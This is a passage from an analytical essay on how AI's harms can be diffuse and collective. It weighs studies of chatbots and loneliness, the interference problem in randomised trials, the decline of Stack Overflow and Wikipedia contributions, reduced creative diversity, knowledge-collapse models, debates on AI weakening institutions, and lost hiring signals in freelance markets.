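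UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which 296 first-year university students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another student, or kept a journal. The chatbot eased negative moods, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The researchers stress that this doesn't show harm. The senior author, psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, points out that students have many opportunities to meet people, so chatbots might be more valuable to someone who has few.

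Chatbots can also help people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, the drop could be regression to the mean, since people tend to join such programmes when they feel worst.

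The relief in these experiments is compatible with the harm in the French one, because a chatbot could make people feel better for an hour but worse over a year. Suppose each daily conversation lowers a man's loneliness by 5 points on a 100-point scale for two hours, but his usual level rises by 1 point a month because he calls his friends less. The relief averages only about 0.6 points over a 16-hour waking day, so by the end of the first month he is lonelier overall. But if researchers always surveyed him just after a conversation, for the first five months he would seem less lonely than when he started. Relief straight after a conversation is a poor surrogate outcome for long-term loneliness. The French participants' ratings suggest that how pleasant people find their conversations is a poor one too.

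### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also ask existing chatbot users to stop, a design borrowed from research on social media. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

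Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). That group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Their working hours, general mood and wider well-being didn't measurably change.

Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. About 84 percent said they used it mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected. Some wrote that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI. If this explains the result, AI can make people lonelier by removing reasons to talk to each other. The relatives and colleagues would lose those conversations too, and a trial that surveys only users won't measure the effect on them.

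An increase in loneliness of a tenth of a standard deviation would be very small for one person, less than a tenth of a point on the four-point scale that Fang and colleagues used. But if a whole population became that much lonelier, about a quarter more people could count as severely lonely, as in the earlier example of mental-health scores.

Two weeks after the trial ended, when people were free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the other group (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). This estimate is larger than the first, but its margin of error, judging by the p-value, is about ±0.13, so the increase isn't evidence that the benefit grew. The result also isn't evidence that a fortnight without AI has lasting effects once people return to their old habits, because the two-week group reported that they were still using AI less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT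 usage data, use didn't differ significantly between the groups, so it is unclear how much their habits had changed.

Dropout makes the result less certain. About 86 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, who had less reason to stay because their bonus was $5.71 rather than $80. The extra people who stayed in the two-week group would make up about 14 percent of its finishers. If giving up AI did nothing, they could account for the whole difference between the groups only if their loneliness happened to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's, which is unlikely. But a gap of less than 0.1 standard deviations would be enough to make the result non-significant. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for what they knew about the people who left.

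The trial also left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week. These may be the people who depend on it most, so the average effect on all users could be larger than the trial found. It could also be smaller, since people who are glad to take a break from AI may be the ones it suits least.

Relative to the one-day group, stopping reduced loneliness more among participants with older ChatGPT accounts. The effect did not vary with how much time they spent on AI each day. This is what one would expect if the effects of AI build up over years, but account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

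### Lonely people seek out chatbots

Surveys can cover more people and longer periods than trials, but respondents have chosen whether to use a chatbot. In a French survey by the research institute CRÉDOC, 40 percent of people who used AI for emotional or relational purposes said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18 percent of everyone else.

That gap could appear even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Suppose 20 percent of people are lonely, and that 17 percent of lonely people use this kind of AI, compared with 6 percent of others. (CRÉDOC found these rates among people with at least four of five complaints such as insomnia and depression, and among people with none.) The proportion of users who are lonely is then

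(0.20 × 0.17) ÷ (0.20 × 0.17 + 0.80 × 0.06) ≈ 41 percent

and the proportion of non-users who are lonely is

(0.20 × 0.83) ÷ (0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.94) ≈ 18 percent.

This is almost exactly what CRÉDOC found, though the calculation assumes that AI made nobody lonely. The survey results would look the same if AI had made some of the users lonely, so a single survey can't show whether it did.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users that has the same problem. Among people with small social networks, heavy use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they used the service mainly for companionship. But heavy users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful had high well-being scores. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, says that in many cases people "actually feel more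 lonely engaging with AI". She may be right, but unhappy people with few friends already have an obvious reason to spend a lot of time with a chatbot.

The study also shows that it is hard to sort users by motive, because relying on their stated reasons would put many in the wrong group. Just under 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described their chatbots with words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

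Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use predicted loneliness, but amount of use did not directly predict it. This suggests that much of the association between chatbots and loneliness reflects who uses them. But if chatbots cause people to lose touch with friends, controlling for network size would hide part of the harm.

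Following the same people over time can help show whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or after it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more in this way tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This suggests that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other, but the study measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

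In the Association for Psychological Science's article, Dunn explains the difference by saying that the broader measure captures something more stable, so any change in it would be subtle. This is plausible, and it would mean that a year is too short to see the most important effect. The result for the single question may also have been due to chance, since the analyses were exploratory. Something else could also have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as breakups and house moves, but people wouldn't report a slowly fading friendship as an event.

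Many participants also stopped answering the surveys. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey completed all four. The study would understate the harm if the people who became loneliest were the most likely to drop out, or overstate it if contented users got bored and left.

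### Effects that take five or ten years

None of these studies followed anyone for more than a year, so they can't confirm or rule out an effect that takes five or ten years to appear. Making the short trials larger wouldn't help much. Suppose chatbots make the average user lonelier by 0.02 standard deviations a year, reaching 0.2 after a decade. The table shows how many people trials of different lengths would need for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

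| Length of trial | Effect by then (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 0.0015 | 6.6 million |
| One year | 0.02 | 39,000 |
| Five years | 0.1 | 1,600 |
| Ten years | 0.2 | 390 |

A ten-year trial with 800 people would be hard to run because hardly anyone would agree to avoid chatbots for that long. Of those who did agree, some would change their minds and others would stop responding to the researchers. Even if the trial kept 90 percent of its participants each year, only about 35 percent would remain after ten years.

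Long-term effects may also differ from those found in short trials. The increase in loneliness in France might fade as people got used to the conversations or grew tired of them, or it might grow as their friends stopped inviting them out. Some effects also take time to appear. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, but the difference became significant only two weeks after the trial ended.

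People were already talking to each other less before chatbots arrived, so comparing loneliness across the whole population before and after wouldn't isolate the effect of chatbots. In recordings from more than 2,000 people, the number of words spoken per day fell by 28 percent between 2005 and 2019, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If people are lonelier in 2032 than they were in 2022, researchers will have to work out how much of the change would have happened without AI.

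The largest gap in the evidence concerns children. The trials recruited adults, including university students, although two of the lawsuits against Character.AI involve boys. Someone who was ten when ChatGPT came out is now about 14, so no study could have followed such a child into adulthood yet. If talking to chatbots during adolescence changes how people make friends or cope with distress as adults, researchers won't be able to measure it until the 2030s. To do so, they would need to start following children now, including enough who rarely use chatbots to provide a comparison.

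## Harms that arise only in the group: the case of shared knowledge

A trial that followed thousands of children into adulthood could still miss some of the harm because one person's use of a system can affect other people's outcomes, an effect called interference. If children who confide in chatbots spend less time with their classmates, those classmates lose company too, even if they have never used a chatbot.

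Interference matters a lot for knowledge, because people share it. A programmer who posts the solution to a bug may help strangers for years. If she asks a chatbot instead, those strangers lose that help, whether or not they use chatbots themselves. Many choices like hers could add up to epistemic degradation, a decline in a society's capacity to produce, check and share knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists "epistemic erosion" among the risks that can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

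### What an ordinary trial assumes

Robert Williams had two possible outcomes, one with the false face match and one without. If outcomes also depend on who else uses a system, each person in a group of n has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, one for every combination of users and non-users. In a group of 20, each person has more than a million possible outcomes.

The classical analysis of randomised trials avoids this problem by assuming that there is no interference, as Hu, Li and Wager (2021) point out in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*. Each person then has only two possible outcomes.

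The assumption is reasonable for a headache pill but not for a vaccine, the example in *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015). If vaccinating one woman stops her from infecting her neighbour, it has changed the neighbour's outcome. If the neighbour belongs to the trial's unvaccinated group, that group stays healthier than it otherwise would, and the vaccine looks less effective than it is.

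### A pool shared by a million people

With shared knowledge, interference could make a harmful technology look beneficial. Suppose a million people draw on a common pool of knowledge. Anyone who adopts an AI system gains 5 units of well-being but contributes less to the pool, which costs every person, including the user, 10 ÷ 1,000,000 units. If a share p of the population adopts the system, the outcomes compared with a world without it are

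user: 5 − 10p

non-user: −10p

The difference is 5 whatever p is, because the loss falls on both groups and cancels out.

| Share using AI | Each user | Each non-user | Gain that a trial finds | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.9 | −0.1 | 5 | −0.05 |
| 10% | +4 | −1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | −5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 90% | −4 | −9 | 5 | −4.5 |
| 100% | −5 | (none left) | no comparison | −5 |

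A perfectly run trial would measure a gain of 5 units at every stage of adoption, even though everyone ends up 5 units worse off if everyone adopts the system. The first user gains 5 units while the population loses 10, but that loss is spread over a million people, and nobody notices losing a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Until half the population has adopted the system, its users are better off than they would be in a world without it, so they have no reason to complain. After that they are worse off, but each would be even worse off if they quit.

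Hu and colleagues separate the *direct effect* of a person's use on her own outcome from the *indirect effect*, its total effect on everyone else's outcomes. In the example these are almost exactly 5 and −10, so the overall effect is their sum, −5. Hu and colleagues prove that if a trial assigns each person independently at random, this sum equals the rate at which the average outcome changes as everyone's chance of treatment rises slightly. Here, raising adoption from 50 to 51 percent lowers average well-being by 0.05, which is 1 percent of 5.

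*Detecting Treatment Interference under the K-Nearest-Neighbors Interference Model* (2022) defines a *total effect*, which compares a world where everyone gets the treatment with one where nobody does. In this example the total effect is also −5, but only because each user does the same amount of damage. If the pool behaved like Kagan's lake, where the fish stock crashes once villagers take too many fish, small increases in use could look harmless until the crash.

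The example also assumes that the pool matters equally to everyone. Suppose instead that at full adoption non-users would lose 12 units from its decline and users only 8, because users can fall back on the AI. The gain measured in a trial would then be 5.4 at 10 percent adoption and 8.6 at 90 percent. The AI would look more valuable as it did more damage to the pool, because that damage would hurt non-users more than users.

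Social media may be a real example of a product that passes an individual test but fails a collective one. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students to estimate the value of TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms made people better off. Once the researchers counted the effects on non-users, the estimates turned negative. They call this a trap, in which active users would prefer the platform not to exist. The AI in the example is also a trap at full adoption, because each person would pay up to 5 units to keep it but also up to 5 to have it disappear for everyone.

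### When nobody is left to compare

Once everyone uses AI, researchers have to ask some people to stop in order to run a trial, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users. In the example, anyone who stops falls from −5 to −10, so the trial again measures a benefit of 5 units from AI. Stopping doesn't restore the pool of shared knowledge, so a programmer who gives up chatbots for two weeks has to rely on public forums that other people have already left.

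Researchers can sometimes measure interference within one population. Hu and colleagues describe a study of farmers where insurance training could affect both those who attended and their friends. Some farmers had more trained friends than others, so researchers could compare them. In the shared-knowledge example, however, everyone draws on the same pool. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) calls such features "irreducible", meaning that they affect people's outcomes but don't vary from person to person within a single experiment.

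A trial that randomised whole towns could detect the loss if each town had its own pool of shared knowledge. But people all over the world use the same Wikipedia, so researchers can't compare it with one whose readers and editors have never had access to chatbots. They can compare the years before and after chatbots arrived, but many other things changed too.

### Better stories that are more alike

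AI could narrow the range of ideas in circulation even if it improves each person's work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned writers to have no AI help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing about the AI.

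Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 percent and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0 percent. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories were 0.87 points closer than those written without AI if their writers could get one idea, and 0.72 points closer if they could get five. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range.

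Rating stories one at a time could not have revealed this similarity. Doshi and Hauser detected it by comparing whole groups of about 100 writers each. This was possible because people who get ideas from the same model can write similar stories without ever meeting.

The experiment showed that the stories became more similar, but not that this harmed anyone. Each reader saw about six stories and, on average, enjoyed the ones written with five AI ideas more. Someone who read a hundred might get bored, but the experiment didn't test this. The design may also exaggerate the similarity, because everyone who wanted an idea for a sea story sent GPT-4 the same prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues that AI tools with varied personas can reduce the effect.

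Other experiments have found similar results. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), three studies found that each human essay added two to eight times as much to the diversity of a collection as an essay by GPT-4, and another study found that ideas people produced with ChatGPT clustered together. GPT-4 wrote its essays by itself, so the first result is weaker evidence about people who use AI for help. A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), concludes more cautiously that people working with AI produce more uniform output "in some settings". *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises existing studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. The size of the effect outside the laboratory will also depend on whether rival chatbots give similar answers. If they don't, people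 who use different ones should produce more varied work.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes evidence from outside the laboratory, including a study of 52,000 chess players. They played better when they used AI feedback, but their opening moves became more alike. The review identifies the same pattern in a study of 67.9 million research papers, where individuals gained but the group's range narrowed.

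Less variety isn't always bad. Chess players may converge on the same openings because those openings are better, and when people learn the right answer to a question, their answers become more alike. Variety is more valuable when nobody knows the right answer and one success is enough for everyone. Suppose 100 laboratories each try a different approach to curing a disease, and each approach has an independent 5 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

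1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

Now suppose AI advice doubles each laboratory's chance of success to 10 percent but leads all of them to the same approach. The chance of a cure falls to 10 percent, whereas it would be about 65 percent if the advice led them to ten different approaches. A trial that compared laboratories with and without AI would find that AI doubles the success rate, and every laboratory would be right to use it. Nobody has shown that AI has had an effect like this on science. To look for one, researchers would have to count the approaches tried across a whole field and find out whether the neglected ones would have worked.

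### The emptying of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. It received 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, but only 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Tangermann reports in *Stack Underflow* that monthly questions dropped from over 21,000 in January 2025 to 3,607 that December.

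Chatbots can't have caused all of Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its start to around 2014, and Poleg (2026), in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, also separates the site's long decline from the later arrival of generative AI. The site also had a reputation for being unfriendly. One person Tangermann quotes thought people were happy to have a tool that "didn't tell them their questions were stupid".

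The best evidence that chatbots made a difference comes from the first six months after ChatGPT's release. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. A slow decline that began in 2014 would not explain such a sudden gap. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) adds that posts about the most widely used programming languages, which chatbots presumably handle best, fell the most. But the comparison with other platforms and regions stops working as chatbots spread to them, so it can't show how much of the later collapse was due to AI.

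A more optimistic interpretation is that chatbots now answer the routine questions and leave the interesting ones to people. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) classified 54,600 questions by difficulty and found that the share of basic ones fell from an average of 33 percent before generative AI arrived to about 7 percent three years later. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs replace coders* reports a study of roughly 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, in which questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT came out.

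That increase can't have lasted, because by July 2026 the whole site was getting fewer than 1,672 questions a month. Harder questions make up a larger share of the total, but their number has collapsed too. The 9.3 million questions average about 130,000 a month, of which around 86,000 would have been more than basic, compared with about 3,400 in December 2025. These figures are rough because they combine different datasets, but a fall of around 95 percent is so large that even sizeable errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

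The decline doesn't seem to be universal. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimated that after ChatGPT's launch, posts rose by 5 percent in Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly, relative to other communities. It ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. An earlier study reported a fall of 8.3 percent in Reddit's advice communities. The new estimate covers only the period soon after the launch, and larger changes came later, so it doesn't show that people still ask each other as much as they used to.

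*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a study which found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The drop in writing is more worrying than the drop in reading, which need not be a loss if people get the same facts elsewhere. With fewer articles written, future readers and AI models will both have less to draw on.

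All of these studies count activity on a website, and none measures how much people know. The old answers on Stack Overflow are still there and mostly still correct. Harm would occur if, for example, programmers took longer to fix bugs in new software because nobody had published a solution. Comparing programmers who use chatbots with those who don't wouldn't reveal this, because the solution would be missing for both groups.

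Kallel and El Louadi point out that public reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. That could still be a loss, because a stranger can't search someone else's chat or correct a mistake in it. But if an AI company trains its next model on the chat, any solution in it would reach other people through the chatbot. Whether shared knowledge has shrunk or just moved from the public to AI companies depends largely on how well such training passes solutions on.

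### Weaker reasons to learn and check

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that as AI becomes more reliable, people have less incentive to understand why something is true. If many people stop trying to understand, a society may hold mostly correct beliefs that few of its members can justify.

This could happen without anyone behaving foolishly. Suppose 10 percent of an AI's answers are wrong, a reader loses 100 minutes to each mistake she misses, and checking an answer takes her 5 minutes and catches every mistake. Checking saves her 10 minutes per answer on average, so she does it and posts her corrections. If the error rate then falls to 2 percent, checking saves her only 2 minutes, so she stops. She now loses an average of 2 minutes per answer instead of 5. But people who relied on her corrections used to lose nothing, and now they lose 2 minutes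 per answer too. If there are 1,000 of them, they lose an average total of 2,000 minutes per answer, which she could have prevented with 5 minutes of checking.

Acemoglu and colleagues build a formal model of this kind of problem, in which a good decision requires both *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Someone who puts effort into a decision learns about her own case and also adds a little to everyone's general knowledge. She ignores that contribution because it is negligible. The AI advises her about her own case but adds nothing to general knowledge.

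Let K be the stock of general knowledge and C a person's knowledge of her own case, both measured by how precise her guesses are. Let G(x) be the chance that a guess with precision x is close enough to the truth. If she makes effort e, her expected payoff is

a × G(K) + b × G(K) × G(C) − e^α ÷ α

where a and b are the values of general knowledge alone and of the two kinds together, and α determines how steeply the cost of effort rises. C is the sum of what she knows already, what she learns through effort and the accuracy of the AI. Because G(C) appears only in a product with G(K), knowledge of her own case is useless without general knowledge. G also flattens out as C grows, so a more accurate AI makes her own effort less worthwhile.

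General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/K′ = 1/(K + kE) + v

where K′ is next period's stock, E is everyone's total effort, k is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and v is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its payoff. This elasticity is ε = 1/(α − 1), so a 1 percent fall in the payoff reduces effort by about ε percent. When the stock of knowledge, K, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to K², while the effort people make is proportional to K^(ε/2). A small stock therefore recovers if ε is below 4 and shrinks further if ε is above 4. For example, if ε is 2, halving K halves effort, but maintaining the smaller stock takes only a quarter of the old effort. If ε is 6, halving K cuts effort to an eighth of its old level, which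 is less than the quarter needed.

When ε is above 4, a society's general knowledge shrinks to zero if the society starts with too little of it or if the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold. Otherwise, the society can keep its general knowledge. When ε is below 4, general knowledge still falls as the AI improves, but not to zero. Beyond some level of accuracy, people still end up worse off in the long run.

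Trials run inside this model would never show harm, because everyone in a given period shares the same general knowledge, K, and people with the AI do at least as well as people without it. As general knowledge disappeared, the measured benefit would shrink towards zero but not turn negative.

The model shows that this kind of collapse is possible but not that it is likely. Kallel and El Louadi note that nobody has estimated the elasticity that the collapse depends on. An elasticity of 4 means a strong response, since a 10 percent cut in the payoff would reduce effort by about a third. Professional training requirements and curiosity would both make people respond less.

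The assumption that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge is also doubtful, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention its role in designing proteins. In a version where AI generates new knowledge but can't fully replace human effort, they find the same pattern, except that the stock of general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. The theory can't determine how low that level is, which is crucial.

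Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want. This is a good objection to the prediction of total collapse. Even a few people who studied medicine for its own sake, or grandparents who passed on what they knew, would keep some general knowledge alive, though it is less clear that they would preserve enough of it.

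*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a different model, in which AI gets worse as more people adopt it. Model collapse is the tendency of AI models to degenerate when developers train them repeatedly on AI output. In this model, using AI for busywork can benefit society, but AI can do harm overall if the habit leads people to use it also for tasks where it makes society worse off. An evaluation of the busywork alone would show only the benefit.

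There is little direct evidence for either model. Kallel and El Louadi discuss an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards. They note that the experiment was small and short, and that neuroscientists dispute what the brain measurements mean. It also measured individuals, so it can't show whether a community knows less.

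### Wider access and cheaper checking

AI could also add to shared knowledge. Individual trials would then underestimate its benefits, as they do with vaccines. If each user in the common-pool example added 2 ÷ 1,000,000 units to everyone's well-being, a trial would still find a gain of 5 units, but universal adoption would leave everyone 7 units better off.

There are good reasons to think that AI also adds to shared knowledge. A beginner who was afraid to post on Stack Overflow can now ask AI as many basic questions as she likes, and some beginners will become experts who help others. Kallel and El Louadi also argue that people may spend the time AI saves them on harder problems and publish what they find. If this happened systematically, they say, the mechanism in Acemoglu's model would fail outright. The number of harder questions on Stack Overflow has collapsed, which is some evidence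 that this isn't happening, though programmers might be publishing their solutions elsewhere.

AI may also make checking faster. The reader stopped checking because it took her 5 minutes and saved her only 2. If an AI tool could check an answer in 1 minute, she would start checking again, and the people who rely on her corrections would benefit too. But the tool would have to catch the original AI's mistakes, and a tool built on the same model may well repeat them.

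*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds a related advantage of variety in another formal model, where AI systems collect people's beliefs and feed them back. In this model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve what people learn, while replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one topic.

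## Weakening of institutions

Nobody can check everything they rely on, so people leave much of the checking to institutions. A medical school certifies that its graduates can practise, a court adjudicates disputes, and an auditor checks accounts for errors. Employers select among applicants, and journals select among papers. Other people then use the results without repeating the work. An institution weakens if its results become less reliable, or if people stop relying on results that are still sound.

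Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year and gets 95 percent of them right. AI-written filings then overload the judges, and their accuracy falls to 93 percent. The number of wrong judgments rises from 50 to 70, but nobody can tell which 20 people would have won before. Most people who lose a case think the court got it wrong anyway. Some victims never appear in the court's records, such as a woman who settles a good claim for too little because she no longer trusts the judges to uphold it. The harm is diffuse because each litigant's added risk is only two percentage points. It is also aggregate because the same judges hear cases from litigants who use AI and from those who don't.

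### The argument that AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that people accept an institution's decisions because experts make them, someone in a known role answers for them, and the institution's members share a purpose and can debate how to pursue it. This debate, they say, also lets the institution adapt without losing its authority. They claim that AI damages expertise, decision-making and relationships.

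Hartzog and Silbey argue that relying on AI for expertise harms an institution whether the system is right or wrong. When it is right, staff get less practice and pass less on to their successors, and when it is wrong, someone has to repair the mistake or it spreads. But this argument doesn't establish how large either harm is. A tool that is right 99 times in 100 and saves an hour each time could be worth some lost practice and the occasional repair, and studies of colonoscopy disagree about whether experienced doctors lose skill at all. Hartzog and Silbey add that AI can only look backwards because it depends on existing data, which is hard to reconcile with its role in designing new proteins.

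Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI hides choices that someone should have to justify. If an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. Software also can't refuse an order on principle, as their example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, did. He judged that a warning of American missiles was false and, against orders, didn't pass it on. This is a good reason to keep a person in such a role, but an organisation can do that and still use AI. Hartzog and Silbey quote a similar proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, in which officials stay accountable and must be able to verify that the AI works. They reply that pressure to save time and money wears such safeguards down. That is plausible, but it doesn't support their claim that AI harms institutions "even in its most optimal deployments".

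They claim that people who deal with flattering, personalised software get worse at dealing with each other. They cite a study of "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the people who had received some, 54 percent came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42 percent as less trustworthy. Some of those judgments may be fair, and people probably think less of colleagues who send them bad work of any kind.

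Even if AI does all this damage, it would destroy institutions only if the damage outweighed the benefits and institutions failed to adapt. Hartzog and Silbey themselves say that adapting is what institutions do best. They would answer that AI weakens this ability by removing the people who would notice that a rule had stopped working. That answer is coherent, but how much it matters depends on quantities they don't measure.

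Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, argues in an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* that Hartzog and Silbey implicitly compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, rather than as they do. The relevant comparison is with the same flawed institutions without AI. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions were already fragile and ineffective, but they don't ask when AI might help.

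Paul Horwitz (2026) reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, and finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. He values the original essay for its attention to the norms and hierarchies that hold institutions together. But he thinks these were already decaying before AI. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when news reporters revolted against the editor of the separate opinion pages and the publisher gave in. He suggests that AI may be speeding up this decline.

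The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admires Hartzog and Silbey's essay but argues in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that its critique is about current generative AI, not every possible kind of AI. That reading would make the critique much narrower, since Hartzog and Silbey also mean it to cover predictive systems such as facial recognition.

### Job applications that anyone can write

Hiring provides better evidence, because researchers have measured what happened when AI made applications easy to write. In 1973, Michael Spence explained how an action can be a reliable signal, meaning that it reveals something an observer can't see directly. Suppose a tailored application is worth $3 to an applicant because it improves her chances, and the effort of writing one costs a strong applicant $1 and a weak one $5. Only strong applicants will write one, so the employer can infer that whoever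 sends one is strong, even if the text contains no proof of skill. If AI cuts the cost to zero, everyone sends one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell strong applicants from weak ones.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looks for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term jobs. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. The site records how long a worker takes between opening a job post and applying, which is a rough measure of effort. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score a large sample of the applications from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they were tailored to the job. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes applications with one click, and its records show who used it.

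| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of an application | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's AI tool) |
| Price cut that would attract employers as much as a better application (one standard deviation) | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire (before = 100) | 100 | 97 |
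| Job completion rate (before = 100) | 100 | 99 |

The later figures in the first three rows are from March to July 2024. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application tended to write a better one, and those who made more effort were more likely to do the job well if hired. Among applications written with the AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer effort from the application.

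Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that almost nothing had changed, because employers still filled jobs and workers still finished them. Employers may have been choosing workers about as well as before, or they may have been choosing worse while AI helped weaker workers finish jobs they would once have failed.

To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if applications revealed nothing and everything else stayed the same. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Ratings, country and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so they couldn't replace the signal. Employers therefore chose more on price, and more able workers found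 it harder to offer low prices because they tended to have higher costs. Hiring fell most, by 24 percent, among workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost.

Nobody has observed these changes in hiring. Galdin and Silbert didn't measure ability directly but inferred it from workers' bids and effort. Their simulation also assumes that the signal disappears completely, although real employers still gave some weight to a better application in 2024. It leaves out tests and interviews, which employers could use instead. A company that interviews everyone on a shortlist would presumably lose less than someone hiring a stranger for a $100 job.

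The simulated harm also looks small if one adds up everyone's gains and losses. Workers as a group lose 4 percent of their surplus (what they gain from the market after their costs), while employers gain slightly because lower wages make up for weaker hires. The total falls by only 1 percent. When a weaker applicant gets a job in place of a stronger one, his gain offsets much of her loss, so a market can get much worse at selecting people without much change in the sum of their outcomes. Someone who thinks hiring should reward ability will see a larger harm than 1 percent. The model also leaves out slower effects, such as people putting less work into skills that employers can't see.

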